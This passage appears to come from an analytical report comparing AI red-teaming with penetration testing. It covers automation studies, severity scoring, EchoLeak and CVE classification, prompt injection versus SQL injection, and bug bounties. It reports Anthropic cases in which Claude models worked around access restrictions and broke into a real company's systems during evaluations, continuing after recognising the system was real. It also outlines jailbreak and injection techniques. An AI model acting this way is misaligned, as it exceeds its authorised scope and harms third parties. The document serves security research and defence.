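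Those people also chose their own method, and the ones who could write an attack script may already have been better or more determined testers. The difficulty of the challenges is less likely to explain the gap, because in the study's breakdown automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although only one or two people had used it on some of them.

One automated session failed 613 times and succeeded on the next attempt, long after most people would have given up. On another challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth try by disguising the request as part of a game. Automated sessions made more attempts than manual ones, but it is unclear how many more. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 attempts for each of 868 automated sessions, which would total about 410,000, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset.

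The study supports the premise about variations. But because Crucible gives every user a goal and checks the answer automatically, the study doesn't test whether software can choose a goal worth pursuing or judge harm.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* examines whether software can choose and set up the attacks. Dreadnode published the paper in May 2026 to present its own agent. It cites an earlier Dreadnode benchmark in which leading models working on their own solved up to 61% of 70 challenges. In the new case study, the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, and its operator wrote no code. This is good evidence that an agent can do much of the preparation.

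The paper is weaker evidence of how well the agent attacks. It reports a success rate of 85%, but its results list 401 full jailbreaks out of 674 attacks, or 59.5%, plus 20 partial ones. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. Of those findings, 152 were neither full nor partial jailbreaks, which is exactly the number rated low in severity. So the reported rate appears to count 152 refusals as successes. The same language model also wrote the attacks and judged the results.

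The paper's title describes a reduction "from weeks to hours", but the case study includes no timing of the same job done by hand. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The 68 goals came from Dreadnode's ready-made collections, so people had already decided what to look for. In the paper's account, people still decide what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk to accept.

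An agent could probably propose goals too, if someone gave it the model card and a description of the users. Neither Dreadnode study tests this. The policy researcher's discovery at DEF CON would make a good test case, because it required a sense of what was worth asking but no attack technique.

Success is easy to recognise when a model leaks a secret, but much harder when it writes a paragraph of legal advice. CSET similarly concluded from the 2024 event that automation takes over the tedious repetition but can't determine which failures to test for, and that what counts as harm is often subjective.

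The argument therefore applies to searching and to much of the set-up, and a team that still does all of this by hand is probably wasting its testers' time. However, *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could limit testers' opportunities to develop expertise. If software does all the routine attacks, beginners may never get the practice they need for the hard ones.

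The same paper argues that automation should protect testers' well-being, and a tool that screens disturbing images could spare people from seeing them. But a participant in *Organization Matters* pointed out that people first have to label harmful material to train these tools.

### Expert time as a measure

The time needed to break a product's safeguards is one measure of the skill required. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that no system is completely secure, so the practical aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. If an expert needs ten minutes to defeat a safeguard this year and two days next year, the safeguard has improved, even though the expert succeeded both times.

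Mulla and colleagues say that successful manual attempts were about 5.2 times faster than automated ones, but the medians they give, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ by a factor of nearly eight. The comparison is weak evidence of which method is quicker, because testers have little reason to script a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes. The times are also measured from the first submission, so they include breaks, even overnight ones, but exclude any time spent writing a script beforehand.

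Leaving out people who fail causes the largest distortion. Suppose ten experts attack a chatbot. Four succeed, after one, two, three and four hours, and the other six give up after eight hours each. The average time to success is two and a half hours, but the group spent 58 hours in total, or 14.5 hours per success. A company that publishes only the average time to success makes its product look weaker than it is. But if one of the four posts the method online, the next attacker may need only a few minutes.

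## How AI red-teaming compares with penetration testing

Companies have long paid people to try to break into their computers, a service called penetration testing, and some now want the same for AI. Spring and Bawa wrote in *AI Red Teaming* in November 2024 that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had begun to receive requests for penetration tests of language models. Such a test may be quite different from an AI red-team exercise, and neither fully replaces the other.

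### Three kinds of security test

A vulnerability scan is an automated check of a computer system for known weaknesses. The scanner typically contacts each machine, identifies its software, and compares the versions with a list of published flaws. A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope and time, to find weaknesses and prove that they matter by exploiting them.

In a cyber red-team exercise, as CSET describes it, people with offensive hacking skills imitate an attacker and usually try to gain unauthorised access to a specific physical or digital target. They need only one route, so they don't try to list every weakness. The exercise can also show whether the defenders notice the attack.

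If the company behind the email assistant bought all three, the scan might find that a mail server runs software with a known flaw. A penetration tester would exploit the flaw to see whether it gives access to customers' messages. A red team whose goal is to read the finance director's mail might ignore the server and phone the help desk for a new password.

Running a manipulation library is most like a vulnerability scan. Both run many stored tests automatically with little effort, and both find only the kinds of weakness that somebody has already recorded. However, a scanner often infers a weakness from a version number, while a library tries the manipulation itself. This is closer to a penetration test, but the library stops once it has scored the answer. If a probe gets an assistant to reveal the names of its internal tools, the library records a leak, whereas a penetration tester would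 go on to find out what someone could do with those tools.

Manual prompting is harder to classify. CSET reports that some experts consider it closer to boundary or stress testing, in which engineers give a program extreme or unexpected inputs to see where it breaks. That comparison fits a tester who gets a chatbot to swear, since the tester gains no access to anything. But the Microsoft operation in which testers started with prompt injections and ended up with private user data was much closer to a penetration test, even though the testers did part of it in plain language.

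### A flaw that prompts don't reach

Microsoft's video-processing case shows what a conventional test can add. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for reading and converting video. This exposed it to server-side request forgery, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker make a server send a request on the attacker's behalf. The server can often reach parts of a company's network that outsiders can't. A malicious video file could trigger the request and potentially give the attacker greater privileges in the system.

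The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits the damage if somebody finds another.

A scanner that could identify the FFmpeg version would probably have flagged the flaw, and a competent penetration tester would examine any server that opens files from strangers. Testing with a prompt library of any size would have missed the flaw because it scores only the model's answers. The flaw was in the program that handled the file, so an attacker could have used the server even if the model refused every harmful request.

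Some flaws outside the model are also hard for a scanner to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which researchers reconstructed encrypted answers from the lengths of the tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. Only a more secure way of transmitting the answers could fix this. Before the discovery, an ordinary scan would have missed the flaw because it wasn't on any list of known flaws.

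Conversely, an AI system can fail even when its servers are fully updated and its passwords are strong. Testers could often jailbreak a Microsoft model by putting instructions in an image. A penetration test for unauthorised access would have missed this, because users were allowed to send images. Similarly, a chatbot can give a bereaved user a harmful reply without anyone having broken in. Only someone who reads the conversation and knows what a good reply would be can recognise the failure.

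A team's tools affect which of these failures it can find. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* uses the analogy of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks are useful for testing the building, but they may give the testers away if they are trying to talk their way past the staff. A team with the wrong tools could miss the weaknesses that matter most to the bank and leave it with a false sense of security. A company that buys only a prompt library takes a similar risk.

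### How the work differs

The table describes typical practice, and individual tests vary.

| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Cyber red-team exercise | Manipulation library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed machines and software | Named systems, for a fixed time | A goal, with limits on the routes | Whatever the tool connects to |
| Threat model | Rarely stated | Stated in outline | A particular kind of attacker | Usually implied by the inputs |
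| Rules of engagement | Permission and timing | Detailed | Detailed, but known to few staff | Often just the tool's settings |
| Tools | A scanner | Scanners, exploit collections, custom code | The same, plus deception or physical entry | A prompt-testing tool |
| Repeatability | High | Depends on the tester | Low | Same inputs, varying answers |
| Report | Known flaws found | Flaws demonstrated | The route taken and who noticed | Failure rates by probe |
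| Retest | Scan again | Try the flaw again | Try the route again | Many runs before and after |

Security people criticise the threat model more than any other part of AI testing. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that cyber red teams can't test everything, so they set out the goals, resources and methods of likely attackers. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI testers for often leaving these implicit, pursuing small gains in the attack success rate and overlooking easier routes to the same result. For example, a jailbreak that extracts a piece of information achieves little if a web search would have found it.

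The complaint that a web search would find the same information is fair for many tests of harmful information. It matters less for tests of agents, which can take actions that a web search can't, such as forwarding the finance director's email.

Real attackers also tend to use simpler methods than researchers do. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded an automated detector of phishing, the use of fake pages to steal passwords and other details. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping or masking images and stretching logos. A library based on such attacks would probably contain fewer optimised strings and more simple manipulations that someone could try in a few hours.

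Conventional testers also have better-established tools. Kali Linux and Metasploit are long-standing collections of many programs that testers can combine. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues described open tools for AI red-teaming as largely research code, often poorly maintained and focused on the model. The best-known tools are no longer poorly maintained, as NVIDIA and Microsoft now frequently release new versions of garak and PyRIT.

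The narrow focus of AI testing tools is still a problem. OWASP notes that each tool it lists covers only some of the threats. CSET gives the example of an attacker who finds a way to send the model inputs that bypass its guardrails entirely. A tool built around prompts isn't designed to test for this.

AI red-teaming results are harder to repeat than penetration testing results because the testers are looking for different kinds of problems. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, engineers can usually reproduce a traditional flaw, explain it and assess its severity easily. When a prompt makes a model produce apparently harmful content, they may not know how often the prompt works, why it worked or which other prompts would do the same, and they may disagree about whether the content is harmful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* warns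 that an attack success rate applies only to the session in which it was measured and may not be reproducible. It suggests running the test several times and using the results as a rough benchmark.

One check can confirm that an engineer has replaced an outdated component, but retesting a generative AI system after a repair is a matter of statistics. If a manipulation worked one time in five before the repair, it would fail on 20 independent attempts in a row only about 1% of the time without any improvement. A run of 20 failures therefore suggests that the repair probably did something. But if the repair merely cut the success rate to one in twenty, the same run would still happen about 36% of the time, so the engineer can't yet call the problem solved.

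Reports also serve different purposes. Sinha and colleagues describe cybersecurity reporting as a joint effort in which the red team demonstrates a weakness, makes a fair case for its severity and works with the host organisation on a remedy. A table of failure rates from a library of known manipulations partly demonstrates the weaknesses but doesn't establish their severity, so someone still has to explain why, for example, a 3% failure rate on one probe matters more than a 40% rate on another.

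### Rules of engagement and the real websites

Rules of engagement set the practical limits on a test, and Sinha and colleagues also include the threat model and the legal position. The host sets the priorities, says what it wants from the report and grants reasonable legal protection. The testers contribute their experience, stay within the limits and report their findings through the agreed channels. Sinha and colleagues found rules of engagement much weaker in AI red-teaming, partly because leading model providers' usage policies often don't protect people who test in good faith.

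AI products also make it harder to establish who can give permission. The company behind the email assistant can authorise an attack on its own software, but it may rent the model from one firm and the servers from another. The assistant may also open other people's websites, which the company can't authorise testers to attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models crossed that line. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases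 had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Some of these actions happened during ordinary internal use, and none of the published categories is a red-team attack on a product. But a red-team tester who gives an agent live tools can cause the same trouble. If testers get the email assistant to forward a message to a working address, a real person receives it.

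Anthropic withholds some details of these cases, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. Its earlier report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), shows more clearly how missing scope rules caused more serious incidents. The company had given its models capture-the-flag challenges, in which they had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access but didn't limit where a model could look. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the internet connection open.

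One fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. It extracted passwords or similar credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. A human penetration tester with a list of permitted addresses could easily have told the two companies apart.

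Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in and out of scope would likely have kept the models off the internet. That seems plausible, but a written rule would not have been enough on its own. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but that did not make it stop the attack. The October cases also include models that worked around restrictions they encountered. Closing the network connection, unlike putting an instruction in a prompt, does not rely on the model to comply.

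Someone also has to watch the test for the rules to work. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July and found three incidents, the earliest from April. By the time of the report, it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic identified only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. In a conventional penetration test, the testers normally have a named contact to call as soon as they reach the wrong system.

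### What the Carnegie Mellon counts show

Sinha and colleagues support their criticism of AI red-teaming by comparing 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. They checked which stages of a typical security engagement each group of papers mentioned.

| Stage or activity | 99 AI papers | 69 cyber papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing terms before the engagement | None | Some |
| Scanning | None | Some |
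| Analysing vulnerabilities | None | Some |
| Exploiting conventional software | None | Some |
| Exploiting an AI component | All | None |

The papers come from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a systematic review published in 2025 by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US government. Six of its seven authors also wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, so the two documents are not independent evidence. According to OODA Loop's *Charting the Evolution of AI Red-Teaming Through a Cybersecurity Lens*, the review urges business leaders to learn from cybersecurity how to fix weaknesses in threat modelling, tools and impact assessment.

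The result partly reflects how researchers choose papers. A search for work on red-teaming AI will mostly return papers in which somebody attacks an AI model, so it is unsurprising that all 99 papers included such an attack. The count of zero among cyber papers also depends on when they were published, since older papers would describe networks with few AI components to attack.

The stages come from cybersecurity, so an AI team might spend weeks deciding which harms to test and which experts to consult without calling this "pre-engagement". A paper about a new jailbreak also has little reason to describe the contract for the testing.

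At least one published AI red-teaming paper contradicts the zeros in the review. Bullwinkel and colleagues list active scanning and the exploitation of a public-facing application among their techniques in the video-processing case. Sinha and colleagues cite that paper elsewhere, so the review either left it out or classified it differently. On the penetration-testing side, Spring and Bawa say that CISA's security assessments, including its red-teaming, already covered AI systems in 2024. Much of this work never appears in a journal because few customers want their weaknesses made public.

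The counts are therefore good evidence about two bodies of writing but weak evidence about what testers do. They show that someone who learned AI red-teaming from research papers would read almost nothing about agreeing on terms or examining the surrounding software, which probably influences how newcomers work. To find out how often real teams skip these stages, researchers would have to examine contracts and reports, or observe engagements.

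### The case for treating AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked how AI red-teaming relates to the security practice it came from. Feffer and two of those colleagues helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which argues from four premises that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming.

AI products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and agents are software, with models surrounded by layers of ordinary code. Sinha and colleagues also say that a vulnerability in a complex AI system is unlikely to come from the model alone. That is more doubtful, because in the image jailbreak Microsoft's testers recorded the model's inadequate safety training as the weakness.

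**Attackers use the weakest point in a system, whether it is in the model or in the software around it.** Red-teaming is supposed to imitate attackers, so a team that tests only one of the two imitates them badly. The video-processing case is good evidence that attackers work this way. But this reasoning applies only to failures caused by an attacker, and Microsoft's testers also look for harm to users who never tried to break anything.

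**Cybersecurity already has some of the practices that AI red-teaming lacks.** Sinha and colleagues list rules of engagement, structured threat modelling, shared tools and procedures for disclosing flaws. They say that extending these would be "easier, faster, and cheaper" than building new ones, although they give no cost estimates. They are almost certainly right about rules of engagement, since most of the wording could stay the same. Cybersecurity has less to offer on evaluating a model's answers, because penetration testers seldom have to decide whether a paragraph of advice is harmful.

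Cyber red-teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and household devices with network connections, so it should be able to cover AI too. But those technologies mainly gave testers new places to look for unauthorised access, while generative AI can also fail in ways that don't involve it.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge much of this difference. They say that models work in areas where ordinary software does poorly and fail in ways that people don't predict, often with no indication of why. Some of the models' weaknesses also have no known patch. They recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists for tests of psychological harm, and chemists or virologists for tests involving weapons. They also accept either a security team with added AI expertise or an AI team with added security expertise. A company could follow that advice without moving anyone to a different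 department, so the proposed merger of the two fields is less radical than it sounds.

### The opposing view and the reply

In the opposing view, as Sinha and colleagues present it, AI and ordinary software differ in kind, and each needs red teams that concentrate on its own problems. Some supporters want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

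Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers take the easiest route through both. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A team testing only the model may see the email assistant's tendency to mistake messages for instructions as a minor fault, and a team testing only the program that sends mail may find that it works properly. Each team could pass its half of the product even though the two halves together could expose the user's private mail. Conversely, suitable controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

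That is a convincing answer to anyone who would keep the two kinds of security testing apart, but it is less convincing about harms that don't involve an intruder. Singh and colleagues want red-teaming to involve the public, address inequalities of power and go beyond technical stress-testing. A security team that consults a psychologist has improved its test, but the company still decides which harms are worth testing. People who worry that a chatbot will treat them badly may want a say in that decision, which better threat modelling of attackers won't give them.

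The case for joint testing is strong when the concern is attacks on a product. Cybersecurity habits such as agreeing on scope and keeping careful records can also help in testing for harmful advice or stereotypes, but the most important expertise for that work will often come from other fields.

### CISA's case for using software testing

Spring and Bawa treat AI red-teaming as part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), a wider category than cyber red-teaming. Engineers use TEVV to check that software works reliably and suits its purpose. In Spring and Bawa's scheme, AI red-teaming belongs to TEVV for AI, which is part of TEVV for software. They define AI red-teaming as third-party evaluation of the safety and security of AI systems. Taken literally, "third-party" would exclude much of the work of Microsoft's red team, which tests its own company's products.

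Their first argument is that ordinary software has always posed safety risks as well as security risks. In 1986, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors can be unpredictable and hard to reproduce, like some failures of language models.

They also argue that engineers already test whether software copes with situations its designers didn't expect. Automated brakes, for example, have to work on slick roads and when a pedestrian suddenly appears. The comparison is reasonable, though a brake has a much narrower job than a general chatbot, so engineers can describe in advance what the brake should do.

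The third argument, that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic", is weaker. Spring and Bawa cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But this limit applies even to programs that behave identically every time. They also cite a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control. This shows that small changes in input can have large effects, not that software behaves randomly. Their best example is race conditions, which can make the same program work on one run and fail on the next.

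CISA's category, software testing, has a clear advantage over the one Sinha and colleagues propose because it easily covers a chatbot that harms a bereaved user. Such a chatbot is unsafe and unfit for its purpose whether or not anyone attacked it. But the category is too broad to help a company decide whom to hire. Spring and Bawa leave the choice of tools and benchmarks to the people doing the work, and say that AI requires some adaptation but not a drastically different approach.

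## Whether a successful manipulation is a security vulnerability

When a manipulation works, the company has to decide whether to treat it as a security vulnerability. If it does, the report goes to a team that rates the severity, arranges a repair and may pay the person who found it. If not, the report may go to a content-policy team, or nowhere. Companies mostly decide based on who the manipulation could harm and how badly, so the same manipulation can count as a vulnerability in one product but not in another.

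### What security teams expect

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to do something the system's owner didn't allow. Security teams expect to reproduce it, locate it in a particular product, rate its severity and, usually, fix it.

A manipulation can meet all four expectations. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) from GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists the affected and repaired versions, so customers can look up their own version and update it.

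GitLab's flaw has the number CVE-2024-3303. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each flaw its own number so that vendors, customers and scanner makers can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Some companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, assign numbers to flaws in their own products. A number doesn't show how dangerous a flaw is. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, one speaker described CVE as a naming system, and another said it identifies flaws without ranking them.

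The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by MITRE, lists classes of weakness. GitLab's flaw belongs to CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell input from the developer's instructions. MITRE's *CWE-1427* warns that indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different class. CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. Because it includes content policy, MITRE's idea of a weakness is broader than most companies' idea of a vulnerability.

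### EchoLeak

A real product was open to an attack much like the one on the email assistant. In June 2025 the security startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that an outsider could email a user and make Copilot leak sensitive information from the user's messages, files and chats, even if the user didn't click on anything.

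The GCVE (2025) record for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 ("high"). Both used the same formula, which combines answers to set questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much private data they could get. They disagreed on whether the damage spread beyond the faulty component and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it. Microsoft answered yes to both, though it rated the second effect as low. Either yes alone would have left the score below critical, at 8.6 for the first or 8.2 for the second. The question about spread is hard to answer for an assistant whose purpose is to reach into other programs, so it isn't surprising that two competent assessors disagreed.

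Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that his team found the flaw in January after about three months' work. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May and finished in time for publication in June. Gruss considered five months a very long time to fix a flaw of this kind, and said Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and there is no known exploitation on record.

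Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had no update to install. They also couldn't check for a repaired version, because the record has a dash where GitLab's has version numbers. This is a drawback of cloud services in general, and customers would have had to trust Microsoft just as much if the flaw had been an ordinary bug on the same servers.

People also disagreed about how to classify EchoLeak. Microsoft's current record puts it in CWE-74, a general class for injection. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has a copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that lists CWE-77, command injection. Neither uses CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, although MITRE had added it in November 2024. Anyone who counted prompt injections by searching for that class would miss the best-documented case. Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025), a study of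 the CVE list from 2021 to 2025, used AI agents to sort the records, which at least avoids relying on each vendor's choice of class.

### Three findings that fit less well

A jailbreak that produces freely available information may be easy to reproduce, but it is hard to call severe. If a user gets a chatbot to break its maker's policy and explain how pin-tumbler locks work, the user has only saved the time it would take to find the explanation in a library book.

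In summer 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four factors: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If the jailbreak takes attackers no further than their existing tools, the scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

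The formula for CVE records measures what happens to the victim's system, whereas Anthropic's draft measures what the attacker gains. A change like this is necessary because a model can answer a forbidden question without damaging anybody's computer. But what counts as "freely available" depends on the attacker's expertise. Anthropic gives more weight to help that would speed up experts than to help that only novices need, so a jailbreak that saved a beginner months of reading could score low. This weighting is reasonable if experts cause most of the damage, but less so if the main worry is a large number of new attackers.

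A manipulation that works only once in fifty tries is hard to reproduce. If it works 2% of the time, an engineer who repeats it 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it work. Even a report that gives the number of attempts leaves a lot of doubt, since one success in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%. But conventional security teams treat some flaws that appear only on some runs, such as race conditions, as vulnerabilities, so an unreliable manipulation can still be one.

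The severity of a manipulation that works only some of the time depends on how easily the attacker can repeat it. At a success rate of 2%, a scammer who sends one message to each of 10,000 users can expect about 200 successes. If each attempt requires a victim to open a particular document and ask a particular question, the scammer may never get the fifty attempts that one success takes on average.

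OpenAI (2026) set a much higher threshold when it launched a bounty programme for safety problems in March. An injection by a third party has to work at least 50% of the time. The rule spares OpenAI's staff from chasing results they can't repeat, but the scammer's attack would fall well below the threshold despite its 200 victims, so a company's own red team would be unwise to adopt the same rule.

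A biased answer to an ordinary question fits the concept of a security vulnerability worst of all. Suppose a chatbot advises applicants with women's names to ask for lower salaries. A tester can demonstrate this with enough matched pairs of questions, but nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The standard severity formula covers losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and none of these has occurred. Retraining might reduce the bias, but an engineer could never close the case. CWE-1426 might apply if the company had a policy against such answers and its product didn't check for them. Even then, a CVE number would do little for customers, because they would have no safe version to install.

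The bias is still just as important, because it could cost thousands of people money without any attacker. Many numbered vulnerabilities never cause that much harm.

A November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* rates prompt injections by their effect. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. It is "important" if the user has to click, and a "content-related issue" if it only influences the model's output. An email that makes the assistant end its summary with a limerick is therefore a content issue, while one that makes it forward the user's correspondence is critical, although both exploit the same weakness.

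Manipulation libraries don't make these distinctions. garak, for example, records a success when a probe extracts a system's standing instructions. Microsoft's classification excludes such extraction, and Anthropic doesn't try to prevent it because the company publishes Claude's standing instructions. But a company that keeps passwords in its system's standing instructions should take the result seriously.

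### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

Programs give commands to databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a space meant for data, such as the name box on a website, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from whatever the visitor typed, so the database never treats that text as a command.

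In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two is dangerous. They look like the same mistake, and many security specialists assume that they will have similar fixes. But engineers can enforce the difference between commands and data in a database because it handles them differently, whereas a language model only predicts more text and has no built-in difference to enforce. Training, filters and marking untrusted text make an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

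He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that has special powers and is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them. An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but with a language model the designer should assume that an attacker can steer it, and should therefore limit what it can do.

David C takes a simple rule from a discussion between two developers, which is that when a model reads a text, its privileges should drop to those of the person who wrote it. Under this rule, an email assistant couldn't open the user's files while it was reading a stranger's message. That would probably have prevented the worst of EchoLeak, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing an invoice in the message with a contract in the user's files, which is the sort of job people buy these products for.

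MITRE's entry on CWE-1427 is more optimistic, and rates cleaning up user input as highly effective. In its example, a program puts two CWE numbers from the user into a prompt, and a check that rejects anything except a CWE number works very well. This advice is sound for products that accept a few fixed kinds of input. It doesn't suit an email assistant, because an email can contain almost any sentence and, as David C warns, an attacker can reword an instruction without limit.

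David C still calls prompt injection a class of application vulnerability, but he doesn't expect it to have a complete fix. He also worries that companies are now building language models into most of their applications without an equivalent of the parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection. SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites used databases and few had protected them. Better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches.

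### Unpatchable classes and patchable instances

Cybersecurity already deals with some flaws that have no general fix. Sinha and colleagues, who want AI red-teaming to become part of cyber red-teaming, give the example of Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. A processor saves time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting them early. Even when it discards the work from a wrong prediction, that work can leave traces that reveal secret data. Computers would be much slower without this prediction, so the industry patches particular exploits where it can, makes the others harder to carry out and adds layers of defence.

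Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, treating an unpatchable flaw as a class and each specific implementation of the attack as a separate vulnerability, much as CWE and CVE do. Under this scheme, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, although the class it belongs to remains open.

Later events fit the scheme well. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes another data-theft flaw, in the personal version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. In November 2026, a record on the *Common Weakness Enumeration* page of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, described a flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon tool for programmers. Amazon fixed the flaw, which could let an outsider use hostile content to run commands in a customer's hosted workspace.

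The comparison with Spectre works because both weaknesses come from something that makes the product useful. Microsoft attributes indirect injection to people's ability to direct a model with plain-language instructions, which is also why they want to use it. But a company can replace its model overnight, while a processor stays the same for years. The Kiro flaw affected agents running certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Engineers therefore have to trace such a flaw to a combination of product and model, and changing the model could accidentally remove the flaw or bring it back.

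The proposal also needs a rule for counting vulnerabilities. If every new wording counted as one, a single weakness could produce many CVE entries. A better rule would count each route by which untrusted text can cause a particular kind of damage in a particular product. EchoLeak would then be one vulnerability, however many ways an attacker could phrase the email. Anthropic's bounty programme similarly pays once for several vulnerabilities with a single underlying cause.

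A CVE Program working group has drafted guidance on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This view fits EchoLeak but is less helpful for a jailbreak that works on the model itself, and so on every product built around it.

Sinha and colleagues expect unpatchable flaws to require longer disclosure periods and more coordination. Openly available models are the hardest case, because their developers can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

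### Where findings go in 2026

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes only after the company has had time to repair it, as Aim did. This requires a reporting channel, but *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors had none and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, harmful outputs 45%, jailbreaks 27% and hallucinations 17%. These rates presumably cover only policies that explicitly included or excluded the issue, since so few vendors mentioned AI security.

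Bug bounties divide findings in much the same way. The table compares OpenAI's safety bounty with Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* (October 2026 revision) and Anthropic's main bounty (May 2026 rules).

| Finding | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that yields freely available information | Out of scope | No bounty, but a separate reporting category | Out of scope, with a separate address for reports |
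| Indirect injection that works once in fifty tries | Below the 50% minimum | Must be reproducible, with no rate given | Must be reproducible, with no rate given |
| Indirect injection that reliably leaks private data | In scope | In scope | Not listed by name |
| Biased answer to an ordinary question | Case by case, if it leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy | No bounty, but a separate reporting category | Out of scope, with a separate address for reports |

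Microsoft also excludes injections that affect only the attacker, and it may refuse to pay for a whole category of vulnerability while it works on a broad defence. If that category has no complete fix, the work could go on for years, and researchers would have less reason to report new instances in the meantime.

Google went further in October 2025 with a new AI bug bounty programme that excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though it still wants to hear about them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The article calls these "content-related issues", so the exclusion may not apply to an injection that steals data.

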